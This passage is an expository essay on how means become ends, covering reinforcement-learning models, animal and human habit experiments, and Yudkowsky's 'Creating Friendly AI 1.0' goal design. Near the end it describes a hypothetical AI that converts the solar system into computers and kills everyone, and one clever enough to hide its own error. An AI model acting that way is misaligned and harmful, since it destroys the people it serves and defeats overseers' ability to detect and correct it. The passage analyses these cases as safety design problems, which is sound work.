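- α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each experience moves the stored value.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards.

The part in square brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the animal expected and what it now has reason to expect. An early act rarely produces a reward directly, so its value comes from the stored value of the next act, which can be out of date.

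Suppose a rat approaches the lever, presses it and enters the magazine, where it finds a pellet worth 10. Let γ be 1 and α be 0.5. After long training, all three acts have a stored value of 10. The experimenter now makes the pellet worth 0 without letting the rat near the lever. A planner that has the pellet's new value will calculate 0 for all three acts before it moves. The caching learner still has 10 for each, because the update rule changes an act's value only when the animal performs it.

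The rat now goes through the series and finds the worthless pellet. On the first trial, approaching the lever leads to pressing, which still has a value of 10, so the update is 10 + 0.5 × (0 + 10 − 10) and the value stays at 10. Pressing stays at 10 for the same reason. Only the value of entering the magazine changes, to 10 + 0.5 × (0 + 0 − 10), or 5. On the second trial, pressing leads to an act now worth 5, so its value drops to 7.5. The value of approaching the lever stays at 10 until the third trial, when it falls for the first time.

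| Trials with the worthless pellet | Approach the lever | Press the lever | Enter the magazine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.88 | 0.31 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The value of entering the magazine falls below 1 on the fourth trial, that of pressing on the seventh and that of approaching on the ninth. With the slower learning rate of 0.1 used earlier for Ruth, this happens on trials 22, 38 and 52. Ruth's 22 purchases assumed that buying boxes was directly rewarding. If buying were two steps away from the reward, she would keep going for 52 purchases. So the subgoals furthest from the supergoal can keep their outdated values the longest. Some versions of the rule pass a surprise back over several steps at once, which would shorten the delay.

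The value of approaching the lever falls faster if the pellet becomes unpleasant rather than just worthless. If the pellet is worth −10 and α is 0.5, the value of approaching reaches zero on the fifth trial, when it would have fallen only to 5 with a worthless pellet. But it still stays at 10 for the first two trials.

Under this rule, the empty magazine in the no-food test gives r = 0 whether or not the experimenter has spoiled the food, so a caching learner's values decline at the same rate in both cases. This matches the behavior of heavily trained rats. Lightly trained rats press less when the food has been spoiled, which a caching learner cannot do without new experience of pressing.

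Daw and colleagues propose that the brain uses both methods, and that the one with the more certain estimate controls each action. Early in training the planner is more certain, because each new experience immediately affects its estimates for the whole series. In a caching learner, the information passes back only one step at a time. With more practice the stored values become reliable, while the planner still makes small errors at every step it calculates.

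In Daw and colleagues' simulation of a rat with one lever, stored values therefore came to control pressing, but the planner kept control of entering the magazine, which is a step closer to the food. Real rats show a similar difference, though they consider that evidence less persuasive. The planner also kept control when the simulation had two acts and two foods, because the simulated rat then had less experience with each act.

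If this account is right, both methods serve the same ends, and caching is sometimes the better way to achieve them. A heavily trained rat that presses for spoiled food is using an efficient shortcut where it fails, and has not acquired a new goal.

Some researchers think that habits involve no value, and that animals tend to repeat what they have often done. The devaluation test can't distinguish this explanation from one based on a stored value for pressing, since both predict that the rat will keep pressing after the outcome has lost its value. Neither explanation involves wanting to press for its own sake, so continued pressing is not evidence that pressing has become an end in itself.

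### Heavily trained animals that still notice

Heavy training does not always make animals insensitive to devaluation. In 1985 Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found that rats remained sensitive after extensive training in experiments with more than one action and more than one reward. This fits the simulation with two levers, and it means that Adams's result may depend on having only one action and one reward.

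The results in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) are harder to reconcile with Adams's. When rats had to press a certain number of times for food, their sensitivity to its value appeared to grow with training. When every press earned food, the rats remained sensitive after extended training, whether the food was devalued by satiety or by illness. Adams's rats had become insensitive on that same every-press schedule.

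*On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports an even longer experiment, in which 44 rats pressed less for alcohol when they had just drunk alcohol than when they had just drunk sugar solution, both after 50 training sessions and after at least 100. The rats varied a good deal, with some becoming more sensitive between the two tests and others less.

In other experiments, insensitivity to devaluation appeared after very little training. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, a lever slid into the chamber at the start of each trial. The 13 rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but insensitive by the sixth. The lever's appearance may have been a strong cue to press, much as the sight of a cigarette packet is a cue for a smoker to smoke.

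Sensitivity to an outcome's loss of value can appear late in training and then disappear. Iguchi et al. (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained groups of 10 or 11 rats for 2, 8 or 16 days. Only the 16-day group pressed less after eating its fill of the reward, and that group no longer did so after 15 more days of training. The rats in the other two groups may not yet have learned which act produced which food. Their insensitivity can hardly have been a habit formed by long training.

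Anthony Dickinson suggested that the results depend on whether animals can tell that their effort makes a difference. When a lever delivers food after a number of presses, a rat that presses faster gets more food. When it delivers food for the first press after a delay, most extra presses earn nothing, so the rat has little reason to connect its effort with the result. Garr and colleagues used the first kind of schedule, and Iguchi and colleagues used the second, with an average delay of a minute. His suggestion explains the contrast between those two studies, but not the disagreement with Adams about rewarding every press.

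The number of times an act has been repeated is therefore a poor guide to whether it still depends on the value of its outcome. Ruth might have been acting on a stored value after thirty Saturdays at the hardware shop, but most of the alcohol-trained rats were not doing so after a hundred sessions. To judge her case, it would help to know whether buying boxes was the only thing she did on a Saturday, and whether she could see each purchase bringing the move closer.

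### When the spoiled food comes back

A stored value should fade once the animal acts and gets the bad outcome. *Stimulus control of habits* tested this with 20 rats, half of which had learned to avoid the sucrose pellets they used to work for. When pressing produced no food, both groups pressed at similar rates. When it produced pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less than the others.

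This is the fourth step of Ruth's test, in which the experimenter allows time for updating. The result favours a stored value over pressing having become an end in itself, because pressing depended on its outcome as soon as it had one. It does not rule out a weaker attachment to pressing itself, which would show only once the rate of pressing stopped falling.

*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* contains an exception. Rats that had previously received amphetamine ignored the devaluation in a test without food. When the nauseating food returned, rats given saline pressed less, but those given eticlopride, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor, pressed about as much as rats whose food was still good. The eticlopride rats did visit the food magazine less, so the devaluation had some effect on them. Of these lever experiments, this one comes closest to showing an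 action that persists despite its bad results. But dopamine is involved in learning from reward, so the drug may have made the rats slow to learn from the bad food, and a single test can't distinguish slow learning from none.

### Tokens and other former means

Many of Allport's examples concern things that people want to have, such as the miser's money, rather than actions like pressing a lever. The closest animal equivalent is a token that an animal can exchange for food. In the 1930s John Wolfe trained six young chimpanzees to use a slot machine that accepted tokens, according to an article in Natural History, a popular magazine. Cowles continued this work, publishing in 1937. The two men's experiments included comparisons of tokens with food, and of exchangeable tokens with worthless ones. According to Brosnan and de Waal (2005), these early studies and a later one show that chimpanzees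 can link the value of a food to a token and respond to both in a similar way.

Any means can motivate an animal in this way while it still leads to a reward. The relevant measure of functional autonomy is how long the animal keeps working for tokens after they can no longer be exchanged for anything.

*Natural History* also describes a monkey called Trader, who exchanged coloured chips for food. Green chips bought bread, which he disliked and would not eat, and yellow chips bought nothing. He still offered both sometimes, usually after eating a lot of his favourite food. The article jokes that he enjoyed making a deal for its own sake. That is possible, and hunger is a poor explanation for offers he made when well fed. But he may have offered yellow chips because they resembled chips that did buy food, or offered either colour because the exchange brought him a person's attention. An experimenter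 could test whether he enjoyed trading itself by offering him the same attention without the chips.

Experiments on conditioned reinforcement provide better evidence. In these experiments, an animal learns to work for a signal, such as a tone, that used to accompany food. Daw and colleagues cite a finding that animals can learn a new response to obtain the signal even after the experimenter has devalued the food. The signal must have kept some of its value, because an old habit can't explain a new response.

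Under the temporal-difference rule, this could happen without the signal becoming an end. Suppose a tone has a stored value of 10 from being paired with food, the food is now worthless, and a new act with a value of 0 produces the tone. With α at 0.5, the act's value rises to 5 on the first trial, and the tone's value falls to 5 because nothing good follows it. The act's value stays at 5 on the second trial, drops to 3.75 on the third and is below 1 by the sixth. For a few trials, the animal works for the tone much as it would if it valued the tone for itself.

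A former means can therefore keep motivating an animal without being paired with the reward again, and can even give rise to new subgoals, as long as the animal has little experience of it no longer leading to the reward. In the model, that experience always gradually reduces the value to zero. The devaluation experiments therefore show that a stored value can outlast its reason for a time, long enough for an animal to work for food it will not eat, but they do not show that the means becomes a permanent end.

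## Experiments on habit, money and substitute measures in people

Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) ask how habits and goals share control of what people do, using an example they credit to Kruglanski and Szumowska. A professor heads for the door he has used for years, although he knows that builders have closed it, then notices his mistake and walks to another. His slip resembles a rat's pressing a lever for food it will not eat, but he corrects it within seconds, whereas Allport's miser and workman carried on for years. Controlled experiments have looked for cases between these extremes, in which people still pursue a former means when they know it gets them nothing.

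### Three days of pressing for snacks

*A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning* (Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, 2009) adapted the rat experiment for people. Thirty-two volunteers who liked chocolate and corn chips were asked to fast for six hours, then pressed buttons while their brains were scanned. One abstract picture meant that a particular button could earn M&Ms, and another meant that a different button could earn Fritos. A reward became available about every ten seconds, so pressing faster earned little extra.

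Half the volunteers trained for two eight-minute sessions on one day, and the rest for twelve sessions over three days. Each then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant and went back to the buttons for three minutes, during which no rewards appeared. The lightly trained group pressed less for the snack they had just eaten. The heavily trained group pressed about as much for it as for the other snack, although their liking for it had fallen as much as the lightly trained group's had. One group had 16 people and the other had 15.

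de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five attempts to produce the same effect.

| What people worked for | Participants | Lighter training | Heavier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock to the wrist | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding a loud noise in one ear | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
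| Coins in a computer game | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Snacks (New York) | 64 | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses |
| Snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses |

Longer practice did not reliably make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of the experiments. In the shock experiment, the researchers disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told participants so. People then cut their avoidance responses by 74 per cent on that side and by 2 per cent on the side still connected. In the noise experiment, people given 48 trials differed from those given 4, which hints at an effect of practice, but people given 96 trials did not differ from those given 4.

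The two snack experiments closely followed Tricomi and colleagues' procedure, without the scanner. In both, the data were nearly four times as likely if training had no effect as if it had one. The heavily trained people in Amsterdam were more likely to say they had pressed without having to consciously remember to, so practice may have changed how pressing felt without making it less dependent on the snack.

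de Wit and colleagues also noticed a possible flaw in the original design. Its participants heard on the first day that they need not keep pressing if they wanted no more of a snack. The lightly trained group took the test that same day, but the heavily trained group took it two days later. The difference between the groups could therefore reflect how recently they had heard the instruction. In the two repeat experiments, participants heard it every day.

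In *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression* (2022), Pool, Gera and colleagues, including Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty, tested whether the original result was typical. Four laboratories registered the main analysis in advance, tested 306 people in five samples, and found no detectable effect of training length in any sample. When the team combined these results with the earlier ones, people adjusted to devaluation by 0.54 standard deviations after one day of training and 0.41 after three. The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance.

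### Why so many people kept pressing

Pool and colleagues found signs of two kinds of participants, a difference that an average can hide. Their statistical model sorted 94 people into a group that clearly adjusted to devaluation and 212 into a group that adjusted little or not at all. About 68 per cent of the lightly trained people and 71 per cent of the heavily trained people fell into the second group. Pool and colleagues suggested that the task creates habits so quickly that most people already have one after a day, so two more days of practice add little.

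They also found that longer training did reduce sensitivity among people who reported little anxiety and worry, while more anxious people were insensitive from the start. Since anxious people may avoid brain scanners, this difference might explain why Tricomi and colleagues got a result that others could not repeat. But the finding came from an exploratory analysis of the 199 people who had completed the questionnaires. Rani Gera and others later ran the experiment inside a scanner and again found no effect of training.

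Vázquez-Millán and colleagues doubt that the people who kept pressing had formed habits. A participant who is full of chips may still want to earn some for later, may think that a high total counts as doing well, or may press because there is nothing else to do. The researchers tested this in 2026 by replacing the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that were worth money. After training, the 107 participants read a message saying that one of the two would now reduce their earnings, so they had much less reason to want more of it.

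Training length again had no detectable effect, but this time most people clearly adjusted. The model placed 71 of the 107 people in the sensitive group, and even the other 36 mostly pressed less for the costly item. Heavy training seemed to make people more likely to adjust, since 40 of the 52 heavily trained people were in the sensitive group, compared with 31 of the 55 lightly trained. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a day's practice had already turned most people's pressing into a habit. The link between anxiety and insensitivity did not appear.

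Vázquez-Millán and colleagues then reanalysed the earlier snack data and found that people whose liking for the snack had fallen least also adjusted their pressing least. The correlation was about 0.2 in Pool and colleagues' data and 0.28 in the scanner data, so incomplete devaluation, as measured by a single pleasantness rating, accounts for a small part of the differences between people. Such ratings are crude and would miss someone who wanted the chips to eat another day. *Kicking the habit* (2018) raises a similar doubt about another human test. It reports that participants knew enough about the outcomes that this knowledge could have guided the responses that seemed habitual.

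These fit the third explanation for Ruth's boxes, that she gets something else out of buying them. That explanation is surprisingly hard to rule out, even in a cubicle with two buttons.

### Breaking the link instead of spoiling the reward

Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, kept the reward the same but changed what produced it, which is closer to Ruth's case. During training, pressing a key in any one-second interval earned coins 60 per cent of the time, and not pressing earned nothing. During the test, not pressing earned coins 90 per cent of the time, so each press lowered a person's expected winnings.

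In the first of the three experiments, 50 people practised one response for 24 two-minute blocks and another for 6. The rule then changed so that pressing prevented the reward. Pressing fell from 90 to 38 per cent of intervals for the well-practised response, and from 88 to 36 per cent for the other. Four times as much practice made no detectable difference, and the other two experiments had similar results. People still pressed in more than a third of the intervals, but they had received no warning of the change and varied widely in whether they thought pressing now prevented the reward, so some of them probably didn't know that it did.

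The clearest positive result came from an experiment in daily life. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023) gave 133 people a phone game in which they could land on a planet and dig for gold whenever and as often as they liked. Each visit cost one unit of gold, and about one in three yielded 15 units. The researchers converted the gold into real money. On the third day for one group, and the tenth for two others, players saw a message that the warehouse was full, which meant that any further visit that day would cost gold and earn none.

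People who had played for longer cut their visits by a smaller proportion. The coefficients of Gera and colleagues' statistical model imply the following numbers for a typical participant:

| Group | Visits on the day before | Visits once the warehouse was full | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short training | 43 | 5 | 88% |
| Long training | 30 | 7 | 77% |
| Long training with extra interruptions | 19 | 5 | 72% |

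The number of wasted visits was almost the same in all three groups. The proportions suggest a stronger habit after longer training, but much of the difference between them comes from how often people were playing beforehand. Gera and colleagues' measure of how much each person adjusted also did not differ between short and long training (0.47 and 0.45, where 1 means no wasted visits). In addition, the game required five visits a day, and the researchers suspect that some people paid for extra ones to be sure of staying in. The experiment is therefore promising evidence that habits grow with practice in everyday settings, but that evidence is weaker than the headline result suggests.

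Habits are easier to detect when people have to hurry. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, participants switched between two sets of learned responses. When they answered within about half a second to a second, heavily practised people favoured the older set more than moderately practised people did. This bias had largely gone by two and a half to three seconds. Practice therefore leaves habits in people, as it does in rats, but a person with a moment to think can usually override them. This fits the case of the professor, who needed only to notice where he was going, but is a poor fit for Allport's workman, who keeps his standards even though he has all day to reconsider them.

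### Points and surplus chocolate

The miser's hoarding is hard to interpret because he might need the money one day. An experimenter can rule this out by having people earn something they cannot keep.

In *Overearning* (2013), Christopher Hsee and colleagues had participants listen to pleasant music, which they could interrupt by pressing a key that played a harsh noise. Participants on the high rate of pay earned one chocolate for every 20 noises, and those on the low rate earned one for every 120. After five minutes the earning stopped, and participants had another five minutes to eat what they had earned. They knew from the start that they could not take any chocolate home.

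The people who earned chocolates at the higher rate earned nearly eleven on average and ate about four. They had listened to well over a hundred bursts of noise to earn the six or seven they left uneaten. This extra effort gained them nothing, because the chocolates were useful only for eating and they had already eaten enough. Someone who judged each additional chocolate by whether they wanted to eat it would have stopped at four or five and listened to the music.

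Fear of poverty cannot explain this surplus, and misjudged appetite would explain one or two spare chocolates more easily than six. Hsee and colleagues concluded that people earn until they are tired of earning, without asking whether they have enough. This is a failure to re-derive, and it doesn't require anyone to value chocolates they won't eat. Boredom may also have played a part, as it may have in the snack experiments, because pressing a key gives people something to do. When the experimenters capped earnings, participants worked less and were happier, which suggests that they had not been working for pleasure.

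An earlier paper by Hsee and colleagues, *Medium Maximization* (2003), shows how points can lead people to choose something they like less. Participants chose between a six-minute task that earned vanilla ice cream and a seven-minute task that earned pistachio. Most chose the shorter task. For another group, the shorter task earned 60 points, which bought vanilla, and the longer one earned 100, which bought pistachio. Most people in this group chose the longer task, even though the points had no other use and most participants said they preferred vanilla.

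The participants seem to have compared 100 points with 60 without considering what the points would buy. They might instead have taken more points as a sign of better quality, as people often do with higher prices. That seems less likely, because they knew both flavours and the points did not change which one they said they liked.

Participants in both experiments made the mistake from the start. Nobody first wanted points for the sake of ice cream, then lost interest in ice cream and kept collecting points. The experiments therefore show that people will pursue a means past its usefulness within minutes of meeting it, faster than anything Allport described, but they do not show a motive changing over time. They also do not show whether participants would stop if someone pointed out the surplus. A participant who stopped would have been inattentive, whereas Allport's miser keeps hoarding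 even though he has presumably heard the objection many times.

### Managers and their measures

A firm that wants satisfied customers cannot observe satisfaction directly, so it may track survey scores. In *Lost in Translation* (2012), Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler use "surrogation" to mean a manager's tendency to treat a measure as though it were the objective it stands for. In their experiments, people in the role of managers did this more when their pay depended on a single measure than when it depended on several measures of the same objective.

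A manager can raise survey scores because the firm pays for high scores, without confusing the scores with customers' satisfaction. Surrogation means that he does confuse the two. Testing for it requires a decision in which one option is better for the score, another is better for customers' satisfaction, and his pay doesn't depend on his choice.

Even then, the manager may get the decision wrong for either of two reasons. He may have come to care about the score itself, or he may still care only about satisfied customers but believe that the score is the same thing as their satisfaction. Re-derivation would not help in the second case, because it would rely on his false belief. Choi and colleagues' finding about several measures fits the second explanation well. When two scores disagree, a manager remembers that neither is the objective, but it is harder to see why the disagreement would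 weaken an attachment to one score for its own sake. If the second explanation is right, surrogation is mostly a false belief, and better evidence should correct it.

### Activities that feel like their own reward

Arie Kruglanski and colleagues gave a general account of how a means could come to feel like an end in *A Structural Model of Intrinsic Motivation* (2018). On their view, an activity feels intrinsically motivated to the extent that a person perceives doing it and reaching its goal as the same thing. They call this means-ends fusion. Fusion should be stronger when:

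- the activity and the goal have often occurred together;
- the goal follows immediately;
- the activity serves that goal and no other;
- the two resemble each other.

Someone who walks to relax relaxes while walking, so the activity and its goal are closely fused. Ruth's box purchases are unlikely to fuse with her goal of living near her grandchildren, because they come months before it and do not resemble it. The account therefore predicts that distant, purely preparatory steps will rarely become ends. In the temporal-difference model, by contrast, outdated values last longest for those steps.

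The account is less clear about what happens when the goal disappears. If fusion makes the activity attractive in itself, people should carry on. If they enjoy the activity only because doing it counts as reaching the goal, it should lose its appeal as soon as the goal is gone. A walker who learns that walking raises her blood pressure might keep walking or stop.

Kaitlin Woolley and Ayelet Fishbach tested part of this in *It's About Time* (2018). They gave some people an immediate bonus for working on a task and others a similar bonus later. People who received the early bonus enjoyed the task more, and more of them kept at it after the bonus had ended. This result favours persistence. The experiment is also the closest of these to Allport's claim, because the reward came first and the interest continued after the reward ended. But a stored value would also last a while after a prompt reward,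 and the experiment did not follow people for long enough to see whether their interest faded.

### Rewards that reduce interest

Other experiments found that rewards can have the opposite effect. In 1971 Edward Deci had 24 students solve puzzles in three sessions and paid half of them for each puzzle they solved in the second. In each session he left the room for a few minutes and recorded how long the students kept working on the puzzles when they were free to do something else. The paid students spent less time on them in the third session than in the first, while the unpaid students spent slightly more.

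Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett found a larger effect in 1973 with nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some children a "Good Player" certificate for drawing, surprised others with the same certificate afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, the children who had been promised a certificate spent about half as much of their free time drawing as the other two groups. The children who received the certificate unexpectedly kept their interest, so the decline came from drawing in order to get the certificate rather than from receiving it.

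Researchers have argued since the 1990s about how generally rewards reduce interest in an activity. Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled the experiments in 1994 and concluded that rewards do not usually reduce interest, with a narrow exception for tangible rewards that people expect and receive just for doing a task. Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments in 1999 and found that expected tangible rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on an activity by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, while praise increased it. Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko replied in 2001 that rewards reduced interest only in activities people already enjoyed and increased it in dull ones. The two sides disagree less about whether the effect exists than about how much it should worry teachers and employers.

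The distinction between dull and enjoyable activities matters most for Allport's claim that an interest can grow out of an outside reason. Lepper and colleagues gave a second reason to children who already drew for pleasure, whereas Allport's student started with a compulsory course that he had no wish to take. The undermining effect therefore doesn't refute that claim, but it does count against a simple version in which any activity that people do often enough for a reward becomes an end. Fusion can account for both results, since a certificate gives drawing a second goal and so weakens its connection to the first. But it would need to predict in advance which rewards will fuse with an activity and which will displace the pleasure in it, and the four conditions above only begin to do that.

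### From three minutes to thirty years

All of these experiments are short compared with the time it takes to form the motives they are meant to explain. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form an everyday habit, with a range from 18 to 254. By that standard, three days of button-pressing or ten days of the phone game is only the start of forming a habit. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* makes a similar point about why five times as many trials, all in one session, failed to strengthen a habit.

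Long-standing habits sometimes behave as researchers expected laboratory-trained habits to. De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there but not in a meeting room. This dependence on place suggests that the habit was tied to familiar surroundings, as with the rats moved to a different chamber.

Training people for longer would not close the gap, because people also gain over the years the other rewards that make the case of the son in the family firm hard to interpret. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to such a life, or remove those rewards when they observe one.

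The final tests were also too short, which is easier to fix. Tricomi and colleagues watched people for three minutes after spoiling the snack, and Gera and colleagues watched for the rest of one day before the warehouse emptied again. Neither period is long enough to tell a fading stored value from a lasting attachment. The phone game could run for months with the warehouse permanently full and the five-visit rule removed. If some players were still paying to dig long after their visits had stopped declining, and could say that the gold was worthless, the remaining explanations would be that they enjoyed the game or had come to want the digging for itself. It is not obvious that these explanations are different.

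## A goal system in which subgoals are only predictions

One likely reason a rat presses a lever for food it will not eat is that it has stored a value for pressing that doesn't depend on the food's current value. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* describes an AI that would have no such independent values. Yudkowsky wrote it for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit AI research organisation, as a design for "Friendly AI", meaning AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them. Friendliness is this AI's only supergoal. It does other things, such as improving its own abilities, only because it predicts that they will lead to Friendliness.

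### How desirability reaches a subgoal

If the AI wants A and predicts that B will lead to A, B inherits some of A's desirability, depending on how confident the AI is in that prediction. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, doing A is worth 14.81 more than not doing it, so an event E with an 83 per cent chance of leading to A is worth 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. If a goal that A serves then becomes less important and A's advantage falls to 10.06, E's desirability falls to 8.35, even though E is still just as likely to lead to A. This is an example of change propagation.

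The AI may store the figure 12.29 to save work, but only as a record of its last calculation. Yudkowsky calls a goal system "cleanly causal" if decisions, supergoals and beliefs describe it completely. In such a system, a subgoal is just a belief that one event leads to another, and the AI drops the subgoal by revising that belief.

The supergoal therefore never has to override a subgoal. If Ruth worked this way, she would stop wanting boxes once her daughter cancelled the purchase, so she would not have to resist a desire for them.

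The AI does not have to discover every link for itself. Its programmers can tell it that B leads to A, which Yudkowsky calls an affirmation, and the AI treats their statement as evidence. In his example, the AI starts out 10 per cent confident that curiosity leads to discoveries. It expects its programmers to affirm this link 90 per cent of the time if the link is real, and to affirm it by mistake once in 10,000 times if it is not. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, the programmers correctly affirm the link in 9,000 and wrongly affirm it in 9. Hearing the affirmation therefore raises the AI's confidence to 9,000 out of 9,009, or 99.9 per cent.

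Most of that increase comes from the AI's belief that its programmers rarely make false affirmations. If one in five of the statements they label 99 per cent certain turns out to be wrong, the AI should start treating "99 per cent" as 80 per cent. Yudkowsky acknowledges some circularity, because the AI's trust in its programmers rests partly on what they have told it. He replies that the AI can test their reliability by checking their statements against the world.

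### When likely steps lead nowhere

Passing desirability back one link at a time can go wrong even when each link usually holds. Suppose a traveller wants to catch a train, and the night bus reaches the station 98 per cent of the time, but only after the last train has left. Someone on that bus has no chance of catching a train. Yet 95 per cent of all people who reach the station catch one, so multiplying the two figures would put the chance at 93 per cent.

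*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* states that C can normally lead to B, and B to A, even if C never leads to A, because descriptions such as "reaching the station" cover exceptional cases as well as typical ones. Reaching the station should stay desirable because it usually leads to a train, but taking the night bus should inherit none of that desirability, since it leads to the station but never to a train.

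When an agent re-derives a subgoal, it therefore has to trace the particular act all the way to the supergoal. An agent that checked only the next step would board the night bus. A caching learner of the kind used to explain the rats values each act by the stored value of the next step, so it would also board the bus if it stored a single value for being at the station, regardless of the time of night.

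### Flashing a monitor to make thunder

Yudkowsky's main worked example shows how an AI gives up a subgoal that doesn't work. The AI has a camera, a microphone and a monitor in a room with a window, and it wants to cause a loud noise. One stormy night it observes that bright flashes are often followed by loud noises within thirty seconds, and that the brighter the flash, the louder and sooner the noise. It already knows that it can brighten the room slightly by flashing its monitor.

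The AI is 80 per cent confident that bright flashes cause the noise. If they do, it expects a flash to produce a noise 95 per cent of the time. In fact, lightning causes both the light and the thunder, so flashing the monitor will do nothing.

A loud noise is worth 100 and flashing the monitor costs 1. The AI also allows a 1 per cent chance that real lightning will strike at the right moment whatever it does. Yudkowsky's calculation then goes as follows:

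- Flashing is worth 100 × (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.95), or 76.19, before the cost.
- Not flashing is worth 100 × 0.01 × 0.95, or 0.95.
- The net desirability of flashing is 76.19 − 1 − 0.95, or 74.24.

The AI flashes the monitor and hears nothing. To update its confidence in its hypothesis, it can imagine 100 possible worlds. The hypothesis is right in 80 of them, and in 4 of those 80 the flash produces no noise. The hypothesis is wrong in the other 20, and the flash produces no noise in any of them. Only 24 worlds fit the silence, and the hypothesis is right in 4 of them, so the AI's confidence falls from 80 per cent to 16.7 per cent. A second silent flash reduces it to about 1 per cent.

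| Silent flashes so far | Confidence that flashes cause noise | Net desirability of another flash |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 74.24 |
| 1 | 16.7% | 14.68 |
| 2 | 1.0% | −0.07 |

The AI stops after two failures, without any equivalent of pain or frustration. A caching learner that started with the same estimate and, like Ruth in the earlier example, closed a tenth of the gap each time would flash the monitor 35 times before stopping. The causal system stops sooner because its hypothesis predicts noise 95 per cent of the time, so each silence is strong evidence against it.

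If the AI expected less of each flash, each failure would tell it less. Changing only the 95 per cent chance in the hypothesis gives these results:

| Chance of noise per flash, if the hypothesis is right | Initial net desirability | Failures before the AI stops |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74.24 | 2 |
| 50% | 38.24 | 8 |
| 10% | 6.24 | 33 |
| 1% | −0.96 | It never starts |

The AI may therefore keep trying an act after many failures if it expected the act to work only rarely and the reward is large enough to make trying worthwhile.

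Yudkowsky compares this design with one in which desirability spreads by association. The second AI would become fond of flashes because they occur together with thunder, and it would keep flashing its monitor without noticing or caring that no noise followed. Mill similarly thought that people come to love money because their love of the things it buys spreads to the money itself.

This is a rather easy comparison for the causal system to win. In the learning models used to explain habits, a stored value also starts by being paired with something good, but it fades when the good thing stops coming. Compared with that kind of learner, the causal system has 2 failures instead of 35, and it can stop at once when it learns that lightning causes thunder. This ability matters more than the difference in failures, because tuning the learning rate cannot give it to a learner that updates only on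 experience.

### Three claims for the design

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* makes three claims about causal goal systems with Friendliness at the top, and presents them as a challenge to other designers:

1. They naturally produce many useful behaviours, and avoid harmful ones, that an associative system would need special effort to get right.
2. They can have any feature an associative system can have, and have it equally well.
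3. They never need significantly more computation. A well-designed one would never be more than 1 per cent slower than an associative system.

The thunder example supports the claim about useful behaviour. Yudkowsky doesn't prove the claim about features, and it would be hard to test because it covers every feature anyone might think of.

The claim about computation is the most surprising, since Yudkowsky says elsewhere that the purpose of subgoals is to save computing power. He argues that computer chips carry out sequential steps far faster than neurons do, so an AI would have time to recheck every parent goal before a major action. But the figure of 1 per cent compares a causal system with an associative one. It doesn't measure how much more computation it takes to keep re-deriving subgoals than to rely on stored ones, which is the comparison that matters for drift.

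He also allows that passing every change through the whole system might take too much computation, in which case the AI could use approximations, as long as it still regarded full re-derivation as the correct standard. But an AI that re-derives its subgoals only approximately can have outdated subgoals, at least for a time. Outside critics have made broader complaints. For example, *SIAI critique*, a mailing-list message, calls the document's model of intelligence inadequate.

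### How a subgoal can still damage the supergoal

In a cleanly causal system, a subgoal that overrides its supergoal makes no sense as a stated belief, and Yudkowsky compares it to a syntax error. But real AIs have limited computing power and fallible builders, so he lists several ways these "subgoal stomps" could still happen.

The AI may not look far enough ahead. Yudkowsky's example is an AI asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. To get more computing power, it turns all the matter in the solar system into computers, killing everyone, including the person who gave it the problem. It had predicted that this would increase its computing power but had not predicted what would happen to the people.

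Yudkowsky's remedy is to check plans in layers. The AI uses quick local rules to invent a plan, then checks the finished plan for wider consequences before acting. Simple features of an action can indicate how much checking it needs. Dropping a refrigerator from a third-floor window needs more than opening a bottle of Coke, and an action that affects a very large mass of matter needs a great deal. He grants that a late check only partly makes up for ignoring a danger while forming the plan. He also warns that a large effect could escape these checks if the AI brought it about through a million tiny decisions that each looked harmless. To prevent this, the AI could sample its small decisions for unexpected patterns, or send every action in the outside world through a single checkpoint.

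Yudkowsky also expects greater intelligence to help. An AI able to dismantle the solar system should be able to work out that people would object, and programmers should see many minor mistakes in the laboratory before a disastrous one. This assumes that an AI's foresight grows along with its power to act, which he doesn't treat as certain. He describes a nightmare case in which an AI makes an innocent error that ruins its goals when it is already clever enough to hide the error but not yet clever enough to find it.

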